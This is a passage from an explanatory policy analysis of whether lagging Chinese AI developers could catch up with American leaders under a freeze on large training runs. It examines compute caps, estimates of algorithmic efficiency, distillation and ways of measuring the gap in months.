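# Catching up during a freeze on large AI training runs: algorithmic efficiency, distillation and inference compute

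## What a training-only freeze stops and what it leaves running

A training-only freeze bans AI training runs above a set size. Developers can still do research, train smaller models and use the models they already have. Limits on computing come up in the debate over whether the United States should slow its AI companies. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, describes a common expectation in that debate that American developers would slow down, Chinese developers would continue at about their old speed, and the Chinese would eventually take the lead.

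Whether they could depends on where better models come from. Larger training runs are one source of progress, and the freeze stops them. But a training-only freeze still lets developers improve their models by finding better algorithms, training on the outputs of someone else's stronger model, tuning a finished model further, and letting a model compute for longer when someone uses it. The developer with the best models when the freeze begins (the leader) and a developer that trails it (the laggard) would therefore both keep improving, and the open question is which would improve faster. In 2026 the leaders are American, with Anthropic and OpenAI in front. The laggards that matter most to the debate are the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai.

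### Which stages of development the cap covers

Developers train a large language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, they feed a neural network trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Post-training is all the training that follows. It includes both training on worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training software adjusts the parameters to make successful approaches more likely. Running the model to answer users' questions is called inference, which also takes computation but doesn't change the parameters.

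The freeze sets a run-size cap, which limits the computation used in any one training run. Such caps are usually stated in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Pre-training has traditionally been a developer's largest run, so the cap restricts it first. The cap does not cover inference. Whether it limits post-training depends on how the rule counts runs. If the rule adds a model's post-training to its pre-training, a developer already at the cap can't tune that model any further. If it counts each round of tuning as a separate run, the developer can tune as often as it likes.

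This drafting choice matters more than it did two years ago. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the research institute GovAI, cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their combined compute. Post-training used about 5% in early 2024 and is projected to use 55% by late 2026, while pre-training falls from 67% to 7%. The later figures are projections, and a shrinking share of a fast-growing total can still be enough for a bigger run than before. Even so, a cap on pre-training alone would cover very little of what these two companies do with their chips now, though it would have covered most of it in early 2024.

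### Counting the computation of a run

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give a general recipe for the size of a run: take the number of connections in the network, multiply by 2, by 3, and by the number of training examples the network processes, counting repeats. The 2 is there because each connection costs one multiplication and one addition. The 3 covers the cost of learning. After each forward pass, which produces a prediction, the software makes a backward pass to work out how every parameter should change, and the backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. That ratio is a rule of thumb. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research institute that tracks AI models and chips, lists ratios from 1:1 to 3:1, depending on the type of layer and on how many examples the software handles at once. For a language model, with roughly one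 connection per parameter, the recipe comes to

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released in 2025, has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them to process each token. Training therefore requires 6 × 22 billion, or 132 billion, FLOP per token. Epoch AI estimates that the whole run used 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which corresponds to about 36 trillion tokens.

An inspector who doesn't know the number of parameters or training tokens can estimate the total compute from the hardware. The second method of Sevilla and colleagues multiplies the training time by the number of chips, their peak speed and the fraction of that peak the run achieves. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, performs 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second if it achieves 40% of the peak. It would finish a run of Qwen3's size in two weeks.

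In the same records, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, from 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and, more speculatively, that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ and xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶. Its estimates for DeepSeek-R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6, all Chinese models from 2025, are between 4.0 and 4.4 × 10²⁴. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore have blocked the three American runs but allowed these Chinese ones, which could have used twice as much compute and still stayed under it. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁵, would have exceeded the cap. The estimates end in December 2025, and both American and Chinese runs have probably grown since.

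### Effective compute, and the gap as a product

Training compute alone does not determine how capable a model is. DeepSeek trained R1 with about a fifth of GPT-4's compute, but R1 came almost two years later and used better methods. It scores 139 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, while the original GPT-4 scores 126.

Effective compute puts hardware and methods on one scale. It is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency is relative to a base year: a method that needs a third of the FLOP for the result that base-year methods gave has an efficiency of 3. If C stands for physical compute and A for algorithmic efficiency, the gap between the two sides is

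gap = (C of leader ÷ C of laggard) × (A of leader ÷ A of laggard)

A leader with ten times the compute and methods twice as efficient is ahead by a factor of 20. If someone discovers a technique that triples efficiency and both sides learn it, both can build better models, and the laggard may pass a level of capability that worries regulators. But the leader is still ahead by a factor of 20, because both sides' efficiency tripled. An improvement narrows the gap only if the laggard gets more out of it than the leader does.

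A threefold efficiency gain shared by both sides leaves the gap between them unchanged only while each can use the new technique in a run of its usual size. Suppose the leader's best model took 10²⁶ FLOP and the laggard's 10²⁵, with equally good methods, and a cap of 10²⁵ then comes into force. Efficiency then triples for both. The laggard repeats its run and gets a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old methods. The leader can do no better with a new run under the cap, so its old model remains its best, and the gap falls from a factor of 10 to 3.3. If the cap were 10²⁶ instead, the leader could repeat its own run with the new technique and keep the factor at 10, at least until the laggard had enough chips for a run that large.

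A factor of this kind can also be converted into months of lead. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American companies have roughly 16 times the AI compute of the Chinese ones, and that this advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Each step in capability multiplies the compute required, so the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute advantage. On the same conversion, a fourfold advantage would give a lead of six and a half months, and a leader that gave up half its compute would lose a little over three months. Evaluators find a lead well short of 13 months, which suggests that something other than compute has been helping the laggards.

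### Run size and chip stock

The factor of 16 describes whole stocks of chips, which a run-size cap does not limit. How much this matters depends on how developers use their chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million went to the final training runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for work such as scaling experiments, synthetic data and basic research. The split is rough because it combines press reports of OpenAI's total spending with Epoch AI's own cost estimates for each released model, and the cost of a final run excludes the trial runs that prepare it. Epoch AI finds that experiments outweigh final runs at other laboratories as well.

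So a cap introduced in 2024 would have applied to about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing. The experiments that used the other nine tenths would have stayed legal if each was small enough, and OpenAI could have moved the freed tenth into more experiments or into serving customers. The cap also doesn't limit how many runs a developer carries out. The data centre in the example above could complete 26 runs of Qwen3's size in a year. OpenAI's spending on compute has grown since 2024. According to Epoch AI, it has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

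A limit on a developer's total chips would restrict experiments, post-training and inference as well as large training runs. It would constrain the leader most, since the leader has the most chips to lose. Under a cap on run size, the leader keeps all its chips and can use them for everything the rule still allows.

How much this helps the leader is less clear. Epoch AI points out that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer from the frontier can reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. The leader's larger stock of experiments then protects its position only as far as it can keep the findings secret. The size of the final run is also only a loose guide to capability. OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. As Epoch AI notes, it then used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5,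 even though no rule required it to.

### Two ways to state the gap in months

"Seven months behind" can mean that the leader was at the laggard's current level seven months ago (the backward-looking gap) or that the laggard will need seven months to reach the leader's current level (the forward-looking gap). Published figures are nearly always backward-looking, because past release dates are enough to calculate them, whereas the forward-looking gap requires a forecast.

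In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) calculated the lag in two ways, using Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. Kimi K3's preliminary ECI score of 155.5 lies between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4-Pro, which puts it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The most capable American model was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, launched in April, with an estimated score of 161. If Chinese models as a group stayed on their trend, they would reach that score in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic did. On Moonshot's steeper trend, the delay would be 8.6 months. These are one person's calculations from provisional scores, and the Mythos Preview score was converted from Anthropic's in-house version of the index. Even so, the difference between a lag of five months and one of nine or eleven is large enough to take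 seriously.

The two measures agree when both sides advance at the same steady pace, but they differ once the leader stops. Suppose the laggard trails by seven months, the leader's progress ends on 1 January, and the laggard keeps up its old speed. On 1 April the laggard reaches the level the leader had reached the previous 1 September, so the backward-looking gap is still seven months. Yet the laggard needs only four more months to reach the leader's final level. The backward-looking gap stays at seven months until 1 August, when the laggard catches up and the gap drops straight to zero.

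If the laggard slows to half speed, perhaps because it had been relying partly on the leader's new releases, the backward-looking figure rises while the distance shrinks. On 1 August the figure is ten and a half months, but the laggard is seven months from catching up. During a freeze, this figure, the usual headline number, would therefore be a poor guide to how close the laggard was. A better guide would be the remaining distance in index points divided by the laggard's current speed.

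### How large the gap is

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. To measure the lag on a given day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and finds the last day when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal.

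Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, while the leading American ones are closed. The lag between open and closed models therefore gives another estimate of the gap between the two countries. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average lag between January and late May 2026 at four months and the average distance at 8 ECI points. Epoch AI's earlier figures, for January 2023 to October 2025, were three months and about 7 points. The four-month figure uses a lenient test, which counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the benchmark scores. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months.

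On scaling01's trend lines, Moonshot gains 13.8 ECI points a year and Z.ai gains 16.2. As a crude estimate, closing the 8-point gap at those rates would take six to seven months. But both companies reached those rates while the leaders kept improving and publishing models to learn from.

The choice of benchmarks can change the measured gap more than the choice of test. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro that spring. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's suite, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its suite beforehand and included private tests that developers cannot easily train for, so its eight-month estimate deserves more weight. But The Decoder, a technology news site, suspects CAISI of a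 political agenda and notes that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap, while CAISI's show a widening one.

Kimi K3 divided opinion further. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI in front-end coding tests. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, found it well behind the strongest American models in cyberattack tests. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models got to step 28.5. On 41 tasks in exploiting software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while the strongest American models did so on 20 of them on average. A model can evidently match the leaders in one field and be far behind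 in another, and a single estimate of the gap in months averages over such differences.

Most estimates from autumn 2026 put the gap at about half a year. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models are three to six months behind, and an Epoch AI comparison that puts Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article says the gap could reach nine months, now that Washington has tightened the rules on renting chips abroad and American companies are making it harder to train on their models' outputs. ChinaTalk also estimates six to seven months.

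Bloomberg Intelligence reached a very different view on 5 October, putting the American lead at 3% on the LiveBench benchmark, down from about 9% in May, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Stanford's AI Index had put the American lead at 2.7% in the spring, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These percentages do not convert into months. Good models bunch together near the top of a scale that ends at 100, so the LiveBench lead of 83.4 to 81.1 may represent a little progress or a lot. Tom's Hardware reports scores of 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one on the broader index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

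All the estimates in months date models by their public release, which probably understates the lead. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. Edwards and Emberson warn that their figure is too low whenever closed laboratories have stronger models they haven't released. ChinaTalk argues that American companies often hold back their best models for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out, and its author's personal estimate is that this adds two months to the lead. Under a freeze on new training, the leader could still legally use its finished but unreleased models. If those are counted, the American lead in autumn 2026 would be eight or nine months.

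## How fast better algorithms cut the compute a capability needs

A cap on the size of training runs limits physical compute, but algorithmic efficiency can keep rising. The faster it rises, the sooner a laggard could match a model from before the freeze. Estimates range from under 2x to 60x a year, where 3x a year means that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third in twelve months. The estimates differ partly because data are thin and partly because researchers have measured different things under the name "algorithmic progress".

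### What counts as an algorithmic gain

Researchers measure an algorithmic improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which you would have to multiply the old method's training compute to match the new method's performance.

Some gains come from the architecture, the layout of the network. Nearly all current language models use the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which replaced the recurrent network. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, put its compute-equivalent gain at about 7, with a 95% interval from 3 to 46. Other gains come from the optimiser, the rule by which the training software adjusts the parameters, and from the balance between model size and training text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Ho,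 Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that correcting the balance cuts the compute needed for a large run by a factor of 2 to 4. Developers can also improve the data by filtering out poor text, paying experts to write examples or having another model generate them. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists data quality as a source of efficiency gains, alongside algorithms and training techniques.

This definition doesn't specify what "the same performance" means. Ho (2024) points out in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* that the compute saved could depend on the benchmark. A new data set full of worked mathematics might save a lot of compute on a mathematics test but almost none on a test of general knowledge.

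It also leaves open which models' compute to count. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho, gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one called BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and used 3% of BERT's training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's training run, that is a gain of more than thirtyfold, but this leaves out the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT could not have existed.

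### Prediction error as the yardstick

Most later work starts from the estimate of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each one predicts the next token in standard collections of text, such as Wikipedia articles. The measure is the loss, which is lower the better the model predicts. Their starting point was a scaling law, a formula that relates the loss to the size of the model and of its training data. In simplified form it is

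loss = P ÷ Nᵅ + Q ÷ Dᵝ

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and P, Q, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to the data. They then added time. N and D in the formula grow by a fixed percentage a year, so a model from 2020 counts as larger than an identical one from 2015, and as having seen more text. The growth rates that best fit the 231 models are the estimate of progress. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the two rates add up. If better methods doubled the effective number of parameters every 16 months, and the effective amount of data every 16 months as well, effective compute would double every eight.

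The researchers tested about 90 versions of the formula on models they had held back from the fit. In their preferred version, the required compute halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7x reduction per year, with a range of 1.8x to 6.3x, and is usually rounded to 3x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relies on a 2024 study for its own range of 2x to 6x.

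The estimate is uncertain for several reasons. Developers adopted better methods and larger runs at the same time, so it is hard to tell which lowered the loss. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that methods improved by a factor of 22,000, but the researchers observed no saving as large as 10,000 in the data. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction and that true progress might be up to nine times slower. In his 2026 essay, Ho calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper and gives a recalculated interval of 1.5x to 64x.

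The estimate also covers only pre-training and ends in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length before answering.

### Benchmark scores as the yardstick

Loss is a poor measure of the gains from post-training. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at mathematics without making it better at predicting Wikipedia. Benchmarks show such gains, but each is useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right.

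Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) got round this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, such that a model scores 50% on a benchmark when the two are equal. The ECI is a rescaled version of this scale. On the original scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the capability of the best available model has risen by about 0.55 units a year.

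To extract efficiency from these numbers, they used a simple relation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The variable k measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b measures how good its methods are. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each family, Meta used the same methods and data for models of different sizes, so compute should account for the differences in capability. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed at that value, they calculated b for each model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Getting the same rise from compute alone would have required e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, times as much compute, so their central estimate of progress is 6x a year.

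The result depends on k, which is estimated from twelve models. Estimating k from LLaMA 2 alone gives 4x a year, while using LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20x. A lower k produces a higher figure because the formula attributes less of the improvement to compute and more to better methods. Across the three model families, the confidence intervals range from 1x (no progress) to 50x. In the same paper, estimating k from all models with known compute lowers the figure to 2.7x, and a plain regression on compute and release date raises it to 20x.

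A more direct approach doesn't use k. One picks a level of capability, finds successive models that reached it with less compute, and draws a line through them. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried this as a check, and their estimates of the reduction in compute ranged from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x. They trusted this approach less than their main method.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that advocates a halt to the most advanced AI development, trusted this method more. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he applied it to models from 2023 to 2025, combining Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on Artificial Analysis's index. He found a separate rate at which the compute needed to reach each level of the index fell. The median rate is 16x a year, which halves the required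 compute every 2.9 months. An average weighted by Scher's judgement of each level's reliability is about 60x a year, which halves it every two months. Scher also took earlier studies into account and expected 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

Trend lines fitted to only a few models can be badly wrong. At one level of the index, the line implies that the compute needed falls 30,000-fold a year. Comparing GPT-5 with Grok 4 shows how such numbers arise. GPT-5 came out about a month later, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. The gap arose because xAI had used a great deal of compute on Grok 4, and the state of the art had barely changed in that month. Yet a fivefold saving repeated every month for a year would compound to a 244-million-fold reduction.

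A comparison of two models from one developer is more informative. Alibaba trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with about a tenth of the compute it had used for Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and the newer model performed better. At that pace, the training compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 40 each year. However, the newer model writes out long reasoning before it answers, so the extra compute for each use offsets part of the saving in training.

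### Catching up and moving the frontier

The three headline figures answer partly different questions.

| Estimate | Period | Measure | What it counts | Rate per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss | Pre-training only; cannot separate better data from better use of data | about 3x | 1.8x to 6.3x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 2023–2025 | 38 benchmarks | Better data and some post-training; leaves out distilled models | 6x | 1x to 50x |
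| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Artificial Analysis index | Better data, post-training and distilled models | 16x to 60x; expectation 20x | 2x to 200x |

Scher measures catch-up algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed for a capability that some model already has. Frontier algorithmic progress is the efficiency gain that helps developers reach capabilities no model has yet had. Researchers can measure catch-up progress directly from release dates, scores and compute, but measuring frontier progress requires a comparison with an experiment nobody ran, such as training a much larger model with the methods of five years ago.

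Catch-up should be faster for several reasons. The first developer to reach a capability doesn't know which method needs the least compute, and may not know that the capability is possible. Later developers know it is possible, often know roughly how to reach it, and can train on the first model's outputs. That last advantage doesn't help to advance the frontier. Ho notes that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach the existing level of capability but doesn't make a higher level reachable.

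The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a laggard under a freeze, because the capability it is trying to match already exists. Scher's estimate includes distilled models, which is right for this purpose if the laggard can still access the leader's outputs. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded those models because they wanted to know how capability depends on the compute used in a model's own final training run. Including them lowered the estimate only from 6x to 5x, but developers often don't disclose whether they have distilled a model, so the division between distilled and other models is unreliable.

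A leader under a cap has nobody to copy, so its new capabilities depend on the frontier rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that, at constant training compute, better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year on the capability scale, compared with the 0.55 units that the best models gained. By this rough measure, a leader that could no longer enlarge its runs would keep a little over half its former pace, although their range of 0.1 to 0.5 units allows for anything between a fifth and nine tenths. The older study is less encouraging for the leader, because Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute 60 to 95% of the improvement in loss to larger models and data sets, and only the rest to algorithms.

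Around 10x a year falls between these estimates and seems a reasonable central figure for catch-up. Ho's guess for overall progress, counting all training compute, is also about 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He made this guess after reviewing the other estimates, including Scher's, and says it might change from day to day. Ho is the first author of two of the three studies in the table, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams.

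### How much of the progress is better algorithms

A gain of 10x a year compounds to a millionfold in six years. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and Ho observes that their designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that much of what people measure is not algorithmic progress in the usual sense. He estimates that changes to the core learning method, beyond the Transformer itself, have improved compute efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. He relies mainly on experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by Gundlach and colleagues. They credit the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, with a factor of about 2, and five smaller changes with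 a combined factor of less than 1.5. Byrnes adds an allowance for newer techniques that the experiments did not cover.

Byrnes sorts the remaining progress into other categories. Some innovations let models handle much longer texts, which is valuable but hard to quantify. Engineers also keep finding ways to use more of their chips' peak capacity, but they can't go beyond 100% of it. Byrnes thinks better data also matter a great deal. He considers reasoning training and similar changes important too, but doesn't think they can sensibly be expressed as a saving of compute.

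Byrnes considers the eight-month halving time largely an artefact of growing training runs. The Transformer and the 2022 correction to the training recipe save more compute in larger runs, so measured efficiency rises as developers enlarge their runs, even if nobody invents anything. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was rising about 4x a year, but Byrnes is sceptical and suspects double counting. If a company buys more chips and has trouble connecting them, the share of peak speed it achieves might fall from 60% to 40%. When its engineers restore the 60%, the company may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although an outsider would see only that it has more chips.

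As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. Excluding cheaper hardware leaves a factor of 100, or 1.9x a year over seven years, and excluding better data too leaves 12.5, or 1.4x a year. The split is a guess, and Byrnes writes that he has never trained a language model and did not examine the case in detail.

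The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides better evidence. Participants try to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set loss as fast as possible on eight chips. They all use the same data, and the organisers keep a full record of each winning entry. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach analyses the contest and finds that efficiency at this scale has risen by about 1.6x a year since 2019, or about 2.2x including gains from better data and better use of data. OpenAI fed GPT-2 the same text many times over, and much of the later saving came from using more text and repeating it less, so he doesn't conclude that data quality accounts for most of the improvement.

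These rates are far below Scher's, but they measure something different. The contest holds the model's size fixed, allows no training on a stronger model's outputs and ends before any post-training. It also covers only very small models, and some tricks that work on them would fail on larger ones. The contest gives a fair idea of how fast people improve the basic learning method, but we can infer little from it about how quickly a lagging developer, free to use every available method, could reproduce GPT-5.

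Ho accepts much of the criticism. He now thinks that most of the progress comes from better data and that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer. But he doubts that data and larger training runs explain everything, because some studies still find fast progress after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data. He also points out that models improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which rules out larger runs as the main cause in that period. He puts the gain from the first reasoning models at roughly 10x on some science and mathematics benchmarks, so at least part of that change can be expressed as a saving in compute.

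Whether a saving in compute comes from algorithms or data matters less to a laggard than whether it can obtain that saving. Anyone who reads the paper describing a new optimiser can use it, but examples written by paid experts stay with the company that bought them. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. If most of the measured progress comes from data, a laggard's rate of progress depends on its data budget and its access to stronger models, and an industry-wide average could overstate that rate.

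### Do later models just do better on tests?

Estimates based on benchmarks may also overstate the compute saving, because developers know which tests the public looks at and can tune their models to them. A recent small model may then match an older large one on the benchmark but fall short of it in ordinary use. Tests that have been public for years can leak into the training data as well.

Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for this effect by splitting recent benchmarks into two groups: those on which a leading developer had publicly reported a score, and those on which none had. They then estimated every model's capability separately on each group. If developers tuned their models heavily to the benchmarks they report, the models should look stronger on the first group. They did, but only by 0.12 units, or two to three months of frontier progress, and random splits of the benchmarks often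 produced differences as large.

This is somewhat reassuring, but with only 19 benchmarks, a real effect could easily go unnoticed. At the paper's own value of k, 0.12 units equals a factor of 2 in compute. If all the tuning had happened within a single year, that year's gain would shrink from 6x to 3x. If it had built up over two years, the yearly rate would be about 4x. The test would also miss tuning to a whole type of task, because that would raise scores on both groups.

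Ho thinks the objection should make people only slightly more sceptical, because models carry over some of what they learn to tasks outside the benchmarks. But DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag grew from two months to eight on CAISI's partly private tests, which suggests a larger correction for laggards. Catch-up rates measured with well-known public benchmarks are probably too high, and Scher's upper figure of 60x deserves the least trust.

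### Matching a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with 10²⁵

Suppose the leader trained its best model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and a cap or a shortage of chips limits the laggard to 10²⁵. The laggard can match that model once the required compute has fallen tenfold. If efficiency rises by a factor r each year, the time in years is

t = ln 10 ÷ ln r

At 3x a year, for example, ln 10 is 2.30 and ln 3 is 1.10, which gives 2.1 years.

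| Efficiency gain per year | Compute halves every | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 12 months | 40 months |
| 3x | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| 6x | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| 20x | 2.8 months | 9 months |
| 200x | 1.6 months | 5 months |

The rows for 2x and 200x are the ends of Scher's interval. Even at the three central rates, the catch-up time ranges from nine months to more than two years, so the laggard would catch up during a one-year freeze at 20x but not at 3x or 6x.

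The wait is measured from when the leader trains its model, so if that model is already six months old when the freeze begins, the laggard has six months less to wait. The calculation assumes that the laggard's methods are as good as the leader's. If they are only half as efficient and the laggard improves no faster than everyone else, it has to wait until algorithms become 20 times as efficient. That takes 33 months at 3x a year, 20 months at 6x and 12 months at 20x. The training run would add 29 days for 10²⁵ FLOP in a data centre with 10,000 chips, at the speeds assumed earlier.

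All of these are times to match one fixed model, but without a freeze the leader would keep training larger models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute of the largest training runs has grown about 5x a year. If the leader kept up that pace, and efficiency rose 6x a year for both sides, the laggard would match the old model after 15 months. By then the leader would be using eight times as much compute as before, and its lead in effective compute would have grown from 10x to almost 80x.

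If both sides were under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, the leader could not pull away like that. Its old model would remain its best until methods had improved tenfold, which at 6x a year would also take 15 months. The leader could shorten the wait by distilling the old model, since it has full access to it, but that would only return it to the level it had already reached. Meanwhile, it could improve the old model by tuning it further, if the rule permits that, and by using more compute at inference. The laggard would then take longer to catch up than the table shows.

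## Whether algorithmic progress would continue under a cap, and who would gain

The catch-up times in the last table assume that methods would improve as fast during a freeze as they did before it. But developers made that earlier progress while their largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, and a cap would end that growth. If researchers need ever larger runs to find better methods, or to benefit from them, progress would slow for both sides. If they don't, the gap would depend on how much each side invents and copies.

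### What it costs to find a better method

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computation researchers had used to develop the methods in two well-documented open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that appear in these models or their predecessors. For each one, he added up the estimated compute behind every model in the paper that introduced it, including those trained only for comparison. Where he could, he also recorded the combined speed of the chips. The Google researchers who introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. The 10,000-chip data centre in the earlier examples could perform that much computation in ten seconds.

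Nine of the innovations took almost no training compute. Most of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors could test them with a few passes through a model instead of training it fully. Some did require a lot of hardware. One method of splitting a training run across many chips took hardware about as fast as 480 Nvidia H100s.

Barnett's full list shows how many of the innovations would have fitted within various limits on total compute:

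| Compute allowed for developing one innovation | Innovations within the limit |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 18 of 36 |
| 10²² FLOP | 24 of 36 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 29 of 36 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 36 of 36 |

Barnett considers two very strict limits, the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 and eight H100 chips. Either would have ruled out only about half the innovations. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also thinks American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states, which probably already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

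A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP is looser than any limit in the table. It is even looser in practice, because the table adds up all the experiments in a paper, while the cap applies to each run separately. But the margin is shrinking. Excluding innovations that took almost no compute, the compute used per innovation has grown about 2.5x a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028 and 10²⁵ about two and a half years later.

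These innovations took more compute to develop than the published figures show, because papers rarely report failed experiments and often leave large-scale testing to others. The highest published figure on the list is 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, so the full total for that innovation would have to be 26 times higher to reach 10²⁵. That is possible, given how much leading companies spend on experiments, but the total would still be spread over many runs. Barnett also notes that researchers with plenty of compute had little reason to save it. Under a strict limit, they would test ideas in smaller models and abandon unpromising ones sooner.

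The larger gap in this evidence is that the list omits everything OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept secret, as well as post-training. When Barnett wrote, post-training generally took much less compute than pre-training, but he warned that this might not last.

### Methods that pay off only in large runs

A method can take little compute to invent and still be of little use in a small run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce a decade of efficiency gains in small models and could account for only a fraction of them. In ablation experiments, they replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes were worth less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains implies that a modern Transformer is 21.7 times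 as efficient as an LSTM, the standard type of recurrent network before 2017, but the researchers measured a factor of 7.9.

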